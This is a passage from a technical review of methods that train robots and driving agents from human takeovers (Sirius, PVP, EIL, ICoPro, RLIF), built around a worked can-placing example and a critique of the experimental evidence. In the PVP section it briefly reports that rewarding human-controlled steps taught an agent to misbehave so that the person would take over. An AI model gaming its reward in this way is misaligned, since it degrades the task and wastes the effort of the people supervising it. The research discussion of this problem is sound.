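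In the can episode, the human takes over at step 26, so Sirius discards steps 11 to 25. The mistake only covers steps 16 to 25. Sirius also discards steps 11 to 15, which are good, because two seconds is only ten steps for this arm. If all the methods used the dataset in the table above, they would weight the episode as follows. The weights in each column average 1 over the whole dataset, so the columns are comparable.

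| Steps | What happens | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Robot grasps and carries the can | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 11–15 | Robot carries the can towards the cupboard | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 16–25 | Robot veers off and presses the can against the door | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 26–33 | Person backs away and lines up | 3.57 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 34–40 | Robot places the can | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

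A window that is too long does less harm than one that is too short. The policy loses some good steps if the window is too long, but other episodes probably contain them anyway, whereas a window that is too short lets the policy copy the beginning of the mistake. Suppose the person was distracted and didn't take over until 20 steps after the arm first went wrong. The first five bad steps would then carry the label *robot* and a weight of 0.46, even though they are the steps that led the arm astray. A long window is therefore safer if takeovers are rare, but if they come every few seconds, it removes nearly everything the robot does.

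### Working and training at the same time

Sirius has two processes that run in parallel:

1. The person records a few demonstrations (30 to 80, depending on the task), and a first policy clones them.
2. The robot starts work with that policy. The person watches, takes over when necessary, and makes sure that every attempt ends in success.
3. While the robot works, a new policy trains on everything stored up to the start of the round.
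4. At the end of the round the new policy replaces the old one, the latest episodes join the memory, and the next round begins.

The policy at work is always one round behind the data, but the robot never has to stop for training.

The memory keeps growing, and most of it is uneventful successes. Liu and colleagues capped it at 500 episodes and compared five rules for choosing which to delete: the oldest, the newest, a random selection, those with the most interventions, or those with the fewest. Deleting the episodes with the fewest interventions was the only rule that did as well as keeping everything, and it sometimes did better. The capped memory held about 15% of the episodes in one simulated task and 30% in the other, and training converged in half the time. The rule probably works because episodes with many interventions contain the most human steps and the widest range of situations.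 It suits Sirius especially, because Sirius's weighting has already removed the bad steps that make those episodes risky to copy.

### What the Sirius experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks. In simulation, an arm fitted a nut over a column and, in a harder task, inserted a hook into a small hole and then hung a wrench on it. A real arm put two gears onto their shafts and packed a coffee pod into a drawer. As with IWR, there were three rounds, each ending when the number of new human steps reached a third of the number in the original demonstrations.

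The researchers compared Sirius with three other methods. They trained IWR on takeovers from its own runs. They trained BC-RNN, a cloning method that takes recent history into account, and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which learns values from recorded data, on the data collected with Sirius. To give IQL the same information about takeovers, they assigned rewards of 1 for success, 0.25 for steps during interventions and −0.25 for pre-intervention steps.

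After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best existing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. BC-RNN did poorly because it copied everything, including the robot's mistakes. IQL failed to learn useful values, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of recorded episodes ending in failure, since the person rescues every attempt. The share of steps that the person had to perform also fell each round, and it fell further with Sirius than with IWR.

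The real-arm figure is less reliable than the simulated one. Each method had one training run per task, and the researchers chose the most promising of five saved policies before testing it 32 times. With 32 attempts, a measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is probably too little to account for a gap of 27%, but a single run can't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

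Ablations on first-round data from the two simulated tasks showed that every class contributed. Performance dropped when Liu and colleagues let the demonstrations' share shrink, when they gave corrections no extra weight, and when they treated pre-intervention steps as ordinary robot steps. When they varied the target share for corrections, success was highest at 50%. It was lower at the corrections' natural share and at the highest possible share, where corrections replaced all the robot's steps. That highest setting is close to HG-DAgger, so the result agrees with what Mandlekar and colleagues found two years earlier.

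Each task had one human operator, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk. The two-second delay may also be specific to that person, because they observed it in their own operator and then made it a constant in the algorithm.

### Corrections in large robot models

Many recent systems start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The model has already learned some general skills from huge collections of demonstrations, and corrections help adapt it to a particular job. The older methods are still used with these larger models. *DeMaVLA* (2026) follows HG-DAgger closely to train a clothes-folding model, adding the corrections to the training set after each round. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues,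 2026) samples corrections more often than other data during training. For a robot arm with a dexterous hand, this raised success by 25% on average over training on recorded demonstrations alone, although that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the extra weight from the benefit of having corrections.

*Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a scheme much like Sirius's, used in an entry that came first online and second offline in the LeHome Challenge, a clothes-folding contest. The entry's developer gave corrections the highest weight and the robot's other steps a lower one, which fell gradually to zero over the five seconds before each takeover. This window is more than twice as long as Sirius's, and the gradual reduction limits the harm if the window is in the wrong place. The developer had no way to score individual actions on the real robot and assumed that a correction is good "by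 construction".

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, went furthest from plain cloning. Their model, from the company Physical Intelligence, learns from demonstrations, from its own attempts and from takeovers. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure, and a second network, the *value function* $V$, learns to predict the number of steps left until success, with a minus sign. The training software then works out how much each action helped:

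$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Every step gives a reward of −1. Suppose the value function predicts 12 remaining steps when the arm starts to veer off at step 16, and 15 remaining steps when the person takes over at step 26. With $N = 10$, the advantage at step 16 is $-10 - 15 + 12 = -13$. If the arm had gone straight to the shelf and had 2 steps left at step 26, the advantage would have been $-10 - 2 + 12 = 0$.

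An action whose advantage is above a threshold for the task gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and any other action gets "Advantage: negative". The model trains on both kinds with the label as part of its input, so bad steps stay in the data as negative examples. When deployed, the model is given the positive label and so produces the kind of action that had that label in training. No delay window is needed, because the predicted number of remaining steps should start to rise when the arm goes off course.

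This evaluation does not apply to the human steps. Amin and colleagues label every correction positive, regardless of the value function's estimate, which they call reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". They question this assumption elsewhere in the paper, writing that interventions disrupt the robot's work and that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. In their system, corrections are used to prevent large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't have found alone, and the robot improves the rest through practice.

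The results fit this division of labour but don't test it directly. The final model completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as a version that had not yet practised on the real robot, and it failed about half as often. Training for cardboard box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. Boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting figure after the second. But the model also improved its output of folded T-shirts and shorts by 50% over two rounds without any corrections, and it reached 97% success in a stricter T-shirt test, again without corrections. Corrections may well have been essential for the boxes, but the main experiments did not include box assembly without them.

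### When the correction is not good

All these methods assume that the human's corrections are worth copying. But the person may fumble, or may move the can away from the door and then hesitate for three steps before lining it up. Sirius gives those three steps its highest weight, and π\*0.6 gives them the positive label. *OHP-RL* (2026) states that, generally, a method that imitates interventions can't perform much better than their quality and coverage allow.

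Some evidence from large robot models suggests that corrections can be given too much weight. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, trained a two-armed robot to close a pencil pouch, put a bottle into a paper bag and fill a snack bag. Training on demonstrations alone gave success rates of 36%, 44% and 12%, respectively. An equal mixture of demonstrations and corrections did worse on the pencil pouch and the snack bag. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the choice of states rather than to poor corrections, because half of the training data now came from situations that arise only after something has gone wrong. A 50% share of corrections worked best in Sirius's own tests, but Sirius fills most of the other half with the robot's ordinary steps, which this mixture left out. The result therefore suggests that a 50% share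 can hurt performance when those steps are missing.

Their own method uses two critics to score steps. One estimates the probability $p$ that the robot will still succeed, and the other estimates how many steps remain. If $A_v$ is an action's effect on the odds of success and $A_e$ is its effect on speed, its weight is

$$w = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p)A_v + pA_e\big)$$

before rescaling. When success is in doubt, the weight depends mainly on whether the action makes success likelier. Once success is nearly certain, speed matters more. Fang and colleagues also avoid crediting the robot for a rescue. In the can episode, only steps 34 to 40 would count as evidence that the robot can succeed, because the robot performed them after the last takeover. A method that credited the whole episode would reward steps 16 to 25 for a success that the person had made possible.

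At first, this scheme gave corrections a fixed weight. When Fang and colleagues later applied the formula to corrections too, the weights averaged 1.0, 1.1 and 0.95 on the three tasks, compared with 0.76, 0.68 and 0.86 for the robot's own steps in successful episodes. By this measure, the typical correction was better than the typical robot step, though individual corrections varied. After further rounds, the best policies succeeded in 92%, 88% and 38% of attempts. That improvement also reflects additional practice, so it doesn't show how much reweighting the corrections helped.

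Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, dropped the assumption from the start. They found detours, hesitations and failed attempts in both demonstrations and corrections, and decided to judge every action by what it achieved, whoever performed it. Their method works in four steps:

1. Take a snapshot of every recorded episode at regular intervals, including the failures, and link each snapshot to the next one in its episode.
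2. Link snapshots from different episodes if they look alike from all three cameras and the gripper is open in both or closed in both.
3. Search backwards from the successful endings to find the smallest number of steps from each snapshot to success.
4. Give each short run of actions a weight that depends on how far it reduces that number, and a weight of zero if it makes no progress or causes a large setback along the way.

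The hesitation in front of the cupboard would get no weight under this scheme, even though a person caused it. Li and colleagues tested the method on four real assembly tasks, such as fitting a graphics card and pushing a memory stick into a slot about a millimetre wide. It had the highest final success rate on all four and reached 91% after a few rounds. It beat a DAgger-style method that cloned everything with equal weight, a method that weighted actions by learned values, and one that used a learned measure of progress. But the DAgger-style method copied the robot's mistakes as well as the person's, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from filtering the corrections.

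The same experiments provide a check on Sirius's delay window. The method doesn't use reaction times, yet in one task it gave the robot's steps before takeovers an average of 0.42 times the weight of normal steps. Liu and colleagues were right that these steps are worse than usual, but a good part of them still made progress, as steps 11 to 15 do in the can episode, and Sirius discards that part. The graph also has faults, because two states can look alike when the robot can't get from one to the other, and the shortest route to success may involve more force or a higher risk of collision.

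Judging a whole action as good or bad may also be too crude. According to *BEE* (2026), corrections tend to be consistent along some dimensions of movement and variable along others. Operators pushing a plug into a socket, for example, might agree on its sideways position but differ in how fast they push. The method learns how consistent people are in each dimension, then keeps the policy close to the human action only where they agree and uses reinforcement learning to choose where they don't. Its average success rate on real tasks was 91.2%, against 57.5% for the better of two rival methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues, who found that real takeovers are further from optimal than ordinary demonstrations, also argue for treating corrections as a loose guide.

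Even with better weights, cloning can't penalise bad actions. A weight can't fall below zero, so Sirius and the graph method can at most ignore steps 16 to 25, and the policy never learns that pressing the can against the door was wrong. π\*0.6 learns from such mistakes, but to find them it needs a success label for every episode and a large value function. A takeover offers a more direct contrast between the person's action and the one the policy would have taken, but cloning uses only the person's action.

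## Proxy Value Propagation: labelling values and spreading them

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), presented by Peng and colleagues at NeurIPS 2023, uses both the person's action and the action the policy would have taken at every step of a takeover. It gives the person's action a high action value and the policy's action a low one, then uses TD learning to spread these values to the steps where nobody intervened. The labels are called *proxy values* because they come from a person's behaviour rather than a task reward.

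### Two labels for each step of a takeover

The software keeps two stores of data, or buffers. While the agent is in control, each step goes into the *novice buffer* $\mathcal{B}_n$ as $(s, a^\pi, s')$. While the person is in control, each step goes into the *human buffer* $\mathcal{B}_h$ as $(s, a^\pi, a^h, s')$. The next state $s'$ in the human buffer always follows from $a^h$. The critic trains on the human buffer with the loss

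$$J^{PV} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h}\left[(Q(s,a^h) - 1)^2 + (Q(s,a^\pi) + 1)^2\right]$$

At step 26 of the can episode, the person pulls the arm back while the policy would have kept pushing. The loss is lowest when pulling back has a value of +1 and pushing has a value of −1. The takeover lasts eight steps, so the episode supplies 16 labels.

The policy then moves towards the actions with the highest values, so it shifts away from pushing and towards pulling back. Peng and colleagues label values directly because rewards didn't work. A reward of −1 for the rejected action would need a next state that nobody observed, and a reward of +1 for the person's steps taught the agent to misbehave so that the person would take over.

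### Spreading the labels without a reward

Every executed action, from both buffers, also enters a TD loss with the reward left out:

$$J^{TD} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h \cup \mathcal{B}_n}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting too fast. The critic minimises the sum $J^{PV} + J^{TD}$. The TD loss would be useless alone, since a critic that gave every action a value of zero would reduce it to zero. All the information about good and bad behaviour comes from the +1 and −1 labels, and the TD loss spreads it to earlier states.

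Suppose a driver has shown the agent how to cross a junction. The agent's own steps on the approach lead to states with highly valued actions, so those steps get high values too, although the driver never labelled them. The agent's data also record how the car responds to its controls, but HG-DAgger discards them.

Like IWR, PVP draws half of each training batch from the human's steps and half from the agent's. Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so in a single buffer the agent's data would far outnumber the human's. Peng and colleagues describe a driving policy that sometimes failed to pull away at the start of an episode, even though the person had demonstrated it several times. Pulling away takes only a few steps, so it seldom appeared in the training batches.

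PVP extends existing algorithms. Peng and colleagues built it on TD3 for continuous controls such as steering, and on DQN for tasks with a short list of possible actions. Both versions use a *deterministic* policy, which always chooses the same action in the same state. Most reinforcement learning agents add some randomness to explore, but this makes the controls jittery, and people found such an agent exhausting to monitor and correct.

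The label loss is closely related to Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method for learning from recorded data without overestimating action values. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$J^{PV} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h}\left[Q(s,a^h)^2 + Q(s,a^\pi)^2 + 2\left(Q(s,a^\pi) - Q(s,a^h)\right) + 2\right]$$

The difference between the two values is CQL's part of the loss. By itself it has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the values move further apart. Values of +10 and −10 contribute −40, and values of +100 and −100 contribute −400. The squared terms stop the values from growing without limit and put the minimum of the loss at +1 and −1. PVP needs a limit like this because it has no reward to set the scale of the values.

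### What the steps before a takeover inherit

Step 25, the robot's last step before the takeover, has no label. It sits in the novice buffer, where only the TD loss applies to it. The best action in the next state is the person's, which is worth about +1. Peng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so the target for step 25 is

$$\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{26}, a') \approx 0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$$

The same calculation gives about 0.98 for step 24 and $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ for step 16, where the mistake began. Step 1, part of a good grasp, gets $0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$. These figures are derived from the published loss, not measured. They hold if the critic fits its targets and the robot's own action has the highest value in each of its states. In that case, the robot's actions get higher values the closer they are to the human's intervention.

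Steps 34 to 40 may get lower values. Nobody takes over again, so no later +1 spreads back to them. Reinforcement learning software usually assigns a value of zero once an episode has ended, so the values of these steps tend towards zero, even though the robot is putting the can on the shelf.

Teegavarapu and colleagues saw a similar leak in a small grid world, where a reward bonus for takeovers spread through a single critic to every visited square. They gave Q-OIL separate critics to prevent this. PVP should be less prone to this leak because it has −1 labels to counteract the spread, which their setup lacked.

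The policy compares actions within one state and never compares step 25 with step 1, so a value of 0.90 for veering off at step 16 does damage only if going straight has a lower value in that same state. Nobody labelled going straight there, so its value depends on what happened in other episodes and on how the network generalises. That value may be low, because going straight can lead to an uneventful success with no human action nearby from which a high value could spread.

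The −1 labels also affect the values of similar states. At step 26, the policy would have kept pressing the can against the door, much as it did in nearly the same state at step 25. A neural network can hardly give one of these actions a value of −1 and the other 0.99, so the value of step 25 will probably settle somewhere in between. The arm may also pass back through places where it went wrong as the person backs it away, and each rejected action there adds another −1 nearby. The labels probably lower the value of step 16 least, because the arm has only just begun to veer and still looks much as it does in a good attempt.

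It also helps that Peng and colleagues advised participants to keep full control for the first episode or two, because some of the +1 labels then lie along ordinary good routes and not just after mistakes.

PVP still assumes that a person who doesn't take over approves of what the agent is doing, and nothing in its loss distinguishes steps 16 to 25. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP doesn't explicitly model the person's delay, unlike COACH, an earlier method for learning from human feedback. They require the person to be attentive throughout training and always demonstrate the desired action.

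Their theory does contain a quantity that delay would increase. Let $\kappa$ be the share of steps in which the agent does something undesired and the person does not intervene, $\epsilon$ the error rate of the person's own actions, and $\psi$ the share of steps under human control. The discounted number of undesired actions during training is then at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1 - \gamma}$$

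In the can episode, ten of the 40 steps are uncorrected mistakes. If every episode were like this one and the corrections were perfect, $\kappa$ would be 0.25 and the bound would be 25 out of a maximum of 100. The bound applies only while a person is supervising, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the policy that PVP learns.

### Expert Intervention Learning puts the delay into the labels

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an earlier method, also treated takeovers as information about values, and it did mark the steps before them as bad. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) and described it more fully in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). EIL assumes that the person lets the robot continue as long as its behaviour is good enough, even if they would have done something different.

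EIL gives each action a cost $C(s,a)$ and chooses the action with the lowest cost. The takeover log becomes a set of constraints on these costs:

- The robot's ordinary steps must have a cost at or below a threshold $B$.
- The robot's last steps before a takeover must have a cost above $B$.
- At each step of a takeover, the person's action must cost less than any alternative.

Training penalises each violation by its size. With $B = 0$, an ordinary step with a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, and a bad step with a cost of −0.2 adds 0.2. Only the threshold and the ordering matter, so EIL isn't trained to estimate exactly how good each action is. It has no TD loss to make costs consistent from one step to the next, so a good rescue can't lower the cost of the mistake that preceded it.

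In their experiments, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 robot steps before each takeover as bad. Sirius later used the same number, but for a different reason. The robot in the EIL experiments was a small car that planned 15 steps ahead, and it would typically consider a bad route for about that long before ending up in trouble. That took much longer than the person's reaction. A window of 15 steps and PVP's loss treat the can episode very differently:

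| Steps | What happens | PVP's value tends towards | EIL's constraint on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Robot grasps and carries the can | 0.78 to 0.85 | At or below the threshold |
| 11–15 | Robot carries the can towards the cupboard | 0.86 to 0.90 | Above the threshold |
| 16–25 | Robot veers off and presses the can against the door | 0.90 to 0.99 | Above the threshold |
| 26–33, person's action | Backs away and lines up | About 1 | Lowest of all actions in that state |
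| 26–33, rejected action | What the policy would have done | −1 | Higher than the person's action |
| 34–40 | Robot places the can | Depends on how the episode's end is treated | At or below the threshold |

PVP's entries for the robot's steps do not account for any sharing of labels between similar states. EIL labels the mistake correctly but also labels steps 11 to 15 as bad, and someone has to choose the window length. Spencer and colleagues report that a poor choice gradually reduces performance to about that of HG-DAgger.

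A small counterexample also shows why HG-DAgger isn't enough. A robot can turn left into a bad state or right into a good one. Whenever it turns left, the person takes over and demonstrates the way out. HG-DAgger stores only that demonstration, so a policy that always turns left and then recovers perfectly has zero cloning loss, and the person would have to keep rescuing it indefinitely. EIL marks the left turn as bad, so its policy learns to avoid it.

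Spencer and colleagues first reported tests on the real car in 2020. They told the driver to intervene as consistently as possible. At a sharp corner, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 223 human steps and EIL after 311, while behaviour cloning still collided after 1,680. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the driver. HG-DAgger's training data consisted largely of sudden recoveries.

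The supervisor was simulated, so its readiness to intervene could be varied. Intervening too early took a lot of supervisor effort and kept the car out of states it could have learned from, while intervening too late gave the car too little guidance. In a second simulator, the supervisor scored similar-looking states very differently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early. Inconsistent timing is a serious problem for a method that relies so heavily on when the supervisor intervenes.

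### PVP's driving experiments

Peng and colleagues tested PVP with real people in 2023. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the agent had to get through heavy traffic and obstacles. It trained on 50 road scenes and was tested on 50 others. In CARLA, another driving simulator, it saw the road from above and was trained and tested in the same town. The methods compared with PVP included HACO, an earlier method from the same group that also learned values from takeovers but didn't bound those values.

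| Method | MetaDrive: human steps | MetaDrive: success | CARLA: human steps | CARLA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 85.7% | 6,600 | 73% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 46.5% | 5,700 | 60% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 13.9% | 4,800 | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 4.5% | 6,800 | 47% |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 7.3% | 5,000 | 20% |

In MetaDrive, PVP succeeded far more often than IWR with less than half the human data. In CARLA its lead was smaller, and it needed more human steps than IWR. PVP also worked in a simple grid world with a door between two rooms, and in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where 16 minutes of training and 1,200 human steps were enough.

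The safety results are more mixed. PVP crashed about 77 times during its MetaDrive training, while TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, crashed about 1,740 times over a million steps. IWR and HG-DAgger crashed even less, 52 and 56 times, but the person was driving for more than three quarters of their training steps. When the trained policies drove alone, PVP averaged 0.90 crashes per episode and TD3 averaged 0.47, although PVP reached its destination more often.

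These comparisons also rest on few runs. Peng and colleagues report a spread wherever they repeated an experiment. PVP is the only takeover method with a reported spread, so the others were apparently run once each. They also reported only the best saved version of every policy. PVP's lead in MetaDrive is probably too large to be chance, but its lead of 13 percentage points over a single run of IWR in CARLA could be. Cai and colleagues, who later used PVP as a baseline, note that experiments with people are slow and vary a lot between trials. For repeated tests, they replaced the person with a neural network and trained each method five times.

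Five students tried the methods in random order and rated each from 1 to 5. PVP scored 4.8 both for doing what the students intended and for learning well, while IWR scored 4.0 and 3.7. For how relaxed the students felt, PVP scored 4.7, IWR 4.5 and HACO 2.3. With five people, the gap between PVP and IWR on that question is hardly a difference.

The control device also affected the results. Players tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it will go, and HACO's unbounded values reinforced those extreme actions. After gamepad training, HACO never reached the destination in tests, whereas PVP succeeded 92% of the time with 7,400 human steps. With a steering wheel, HACO succeeded 35.5% of the time and PVP 80.8%.

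### Which parts of PVP matter

Peng and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time:

| Change to PVP | MetaDrive success | CARLA success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 73% |
| No TD loss | 22.0% | not tested |
| The simulator's reward added | 75.5% | 46.7% |
| No equal sampling | not tested | 33% |
| No novice buffer | not tested | 33% |
| CQL's loss in place of PVP's labels | not tested | 26.6% |
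| Random variation in the policy's actions | not tested | 20% |

The first change, removing the TD loss, is the most informative. The agent still learned from every takeover but could not spread the labels to other steps, and its success rate fell from 85.7% to 22.0%. The takeovers came from a real person with a reaction delay, so the steps before them probably inherited some undeserved value. Even so, spreading the labels evidently did much more good than harm here, though that may not be true of tasks where mistakes develop slowly and people wait longer before stepping in.

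Adding the simulator's reward didn't help, possibly because it rewarded things that the person did not value. When the policy's actions varied randomly, the person had to supply 12,300 steps, nearly twice the usual number, and participants said the car often oscillated and was hard to catch when it suddenly headed for a side road. This version also used a different underlying algorithm, so the randomness may not explain the whole drop in performance. Making HACO's policy deterministic didn't improve it.

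*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) replaces PVP's single values with probability distributions. Training moves the distribution for the person's action towards +1 and the one for the rejected action towards −1, while a second value network helps determine how much to trust the policy. The aim is to rely less on human intervention, which remains PVP's main drawback.

### PVP4Real: from simulators to physical robots

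All of PVP's original experiments took place in simulators and games. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) adapted it for physical robots under the name PVP4Real. The critic trains as before, but the policy now has a behaviour cloning term as well:

$$J_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, a^\pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h}\left[\ln \pi(a^h \mid s)\right]$$

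In PVP, the person's action affects the policy only through the critic, which takes time to learn. The second term trains the policy directly on the person's actions in the states where they took over, which keeps it close to human behaviour while the critic's estimates are still poor. It also makes a bad correction more harmful, because the policy is trained to copy the action as well as to favour it for its high value.

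The researchers trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. In one task, the delivery robot had to drive down a corridor using only colour and depth images, avoid obstacles and people, and stop if somebody stepped in front of it. In the other task, each robot had to follow a person from about four metres away, using the position of the person's outline in the camera image. Training took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes.

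| Corridor test (20 trials each) | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

The cloned policy got stuck facing walls and stopped unnecessarily. In the person-following task, the four-legged robot succeeded in every test trial after PVP4Real training, including those with a sharp turn that nobody had demonstrated. The cloned policy failed on that turn every time because it couldn't recover once the person had left its view.

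This is good evidence that takeovers can train a robot quickly on simple tasks with two controls, speed and turning. It shows little about how much the value labels helped, because behaviour cloning was the only other method tested on the physical robots. HG-DAgger would also have had examples of recovery to learn from, and might have closed much of the gap.

In a MetaDrive comparison of takeover methods, with eight runs per method, PVP4Real completed the task more often than EIL and HACO with less expert intervention, and it needed less intervention than the original PVP. But the expert was a trained policy that took over whenever it gave the agent's action a probability below 5%. It had no reaction delay, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a takeover comes late and its value propagates back to the mistakes before it. Peng and colleagues object that EIL needs a carefully tuned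 window to decide which steps led to the takeover, but such a window is easy to omit when the supervisor reacts without delay.

### ICoPro: choosing the step to correct afterwards

A person who corrects the agent after it has acted can label the mistake itself. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, developed ICoPro on this principle. In the can episode, the person could watch the recording, stop at step 16 and indicate that the arm should have kept going straight. The reaction delay no longer matters. ICoPro repeats three phases:

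1. The agent acts, and the person reviews short segments of what it did. They can choose a state and give a better action for it, or leave the segment alone if nothing is wrong.
2. The critic trains on all the corrections so far until it usually ranks the corrected action first.
3. The critic trains by TD learning on the agent's recorded steps, which spreads the effect of the corrections, while continuing to train on the corrections themselves.

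The third phase uses a *proxy reward*, a rough reward written by a designer that may be wrong in places. PVP has no such reward. The proxy reward and the human corrections are meant to compensate for each other, since a person can correct bad habits that the reward encourages, and the reward can outweigh some bad corrections.

ICoPro also labels values differently. For a corrected action $a^h$, it uses the *margin loss*

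$$\mathcal{L} = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + m(a^h,a)\right] - Q(s,a^h)$$

where $m$ is zero for the corrected action and a fixed margin for every other action. With a margin of 0.1, suppose the corrected action has a value of 0.4 and the best alternative has 0.5. The loss is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and it falls to zero once the corrected action leads by at least 0.1. This requires a gap between the two values but leaves them free to follow the scale of the rewards, whereas PVP always pulls them to +1 and −1.

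Jiang and colleagues label at most 1% of the agent's steps. For the rest, the third phase uses *pseudo-labels*, treating the action that an earlier copy of the critic rated highest as if a person had recommended it. This saves labelling effort and stops the policy from changing too quickly. The method handles only tasks with a finite list of actions, so it would need changes to control a steering angle.

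Jiang and colleagues adapted PVP's labels to the same setting, with and without proxy rewards, and compared them with ICoPro on Atari games. Trained agents stood in for the person. They also tried a simpler method that uses the margin loss and the rewards but has no pseudo-labels or second phase. The scores with the larger labelling budget were:

| Game | Simulated labeller | ICoPro | Margin loss and rewards | PVP's labels and rewards |
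|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 1,275 | 1,155 | 771 |
| Boxing | 66 | 62 | 42 | 13 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 23,344 | 17,814 | 7,729 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because those methods differ mainly in how they turn corrections into values. The margin loss clearly did better than PVP. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to PVP's fixed labels, which can't adapt to rewards on a different scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version of PVP without rewards had no such mismatch and did even worse in five of seven games. Neither version received takeovers, so PVP had no human recoveries to learn from, only isolated labels for actions nobody had carried out.

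ICoPro remained robust when Jiang and colleagues replaced some corrections with random actions, as long as fewer than a quarter were random. However, their simulated labellers had an advantage over people, because they found the worst mistake in each segment by comparing action values.

In tests with real people, the agent learned useful behaviour from fewer than 500 corrections. In Seaquest, a submarine game whose proxy reward didn't properly reward rescuing divers, it rescued 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeller and 2.1 for a policy cloned from the human corrections. On a simulated motorway, it drove very fast and crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for the cloned policy.

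## Takeovers as rewards and as guides to exploration: RLIF, HIL-SERL and Q-OIL

PVP and ICoPro both train the critic with special losses. RLIF, HIL-SERL and Q-OIL instead leave the reinforcement learning algorithm alone and change only the rewards or the data it trains on. RLIF penalises every takeover, HIL-SERL adds corrections to the data of a robot that already has a task reward, and Q-OIL gives a small bonus for human-controlled steps. Their experiments mostly use RLPD, an off-policy algorithm that draws half of each training batch from earlier data, such as demonstrations, and half from the agent's own experience.

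### RLIF: one penalty per takeover

It is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that clones the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have learned not to get so close. RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) therefore learns from the moment of the takeover and doesn't try to copy the correction. The reward for step $t$ is

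$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The policy acts, and the person takes over when its behaviour looks poor. They can steer for a few steps before handing back control.
2. The software gives every step its reward and stores it, whoever performed it.
3. RLPD trains on all the stored steps, including a few demonstrations that have a reward of 0 throughout.

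In the can episode, step 25 gets −1 and the other 39 steps get 0. TD learning spreads the penalty backwards. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, step 24 is worth −0.99 and step 16, where the arm first veered off, is worth $-0.99^9 \approx -0.91$. PVP's loss pulls the value of step 16 towards +0.90.

The penalty also reaches good steps such as step 1, which has a value of about −0.79 although it was part of a sound grasp. But these values hold only as long as the policy keeps veering off at step 16, because each TD update depends on what the current policy would do next. If the arm goes straight from the same place in another attempt and nobody takes over, going straight is then worth about 0, the policy switches to it, and the value of the grasp rises back towards 0. Veering off keeps its low value. EIL needs somebody to choose how many steps before a takeover count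 as bad, whereas RLIF can find the start of the mistake by comparing attempts, provided there are enough of them.

The person's own steps, 26 to 33, enter the same data with a reward of 0. The critic can learn a way out of trouble from them, but no part of the loss trains the policy to copy them, so a clumsy correction does little direct harm. RLIF's reward also doesn't favour a quick correction over a slow one. If the person hesitates for three steps in front of the cupboard, those steps get a reward of 0, like any others that don't lead to a takeover.

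Luo and colleagues first checked the idea in a 6 by 6 grid, where they could calculate values exactly and rule out errors from neural networks or limited data. The agent had to follow a set route from corner to corner. RLIF's values differed from those of the true task, but its policy matched the best policy all along the route.

### A supervisor who judges better than they steer

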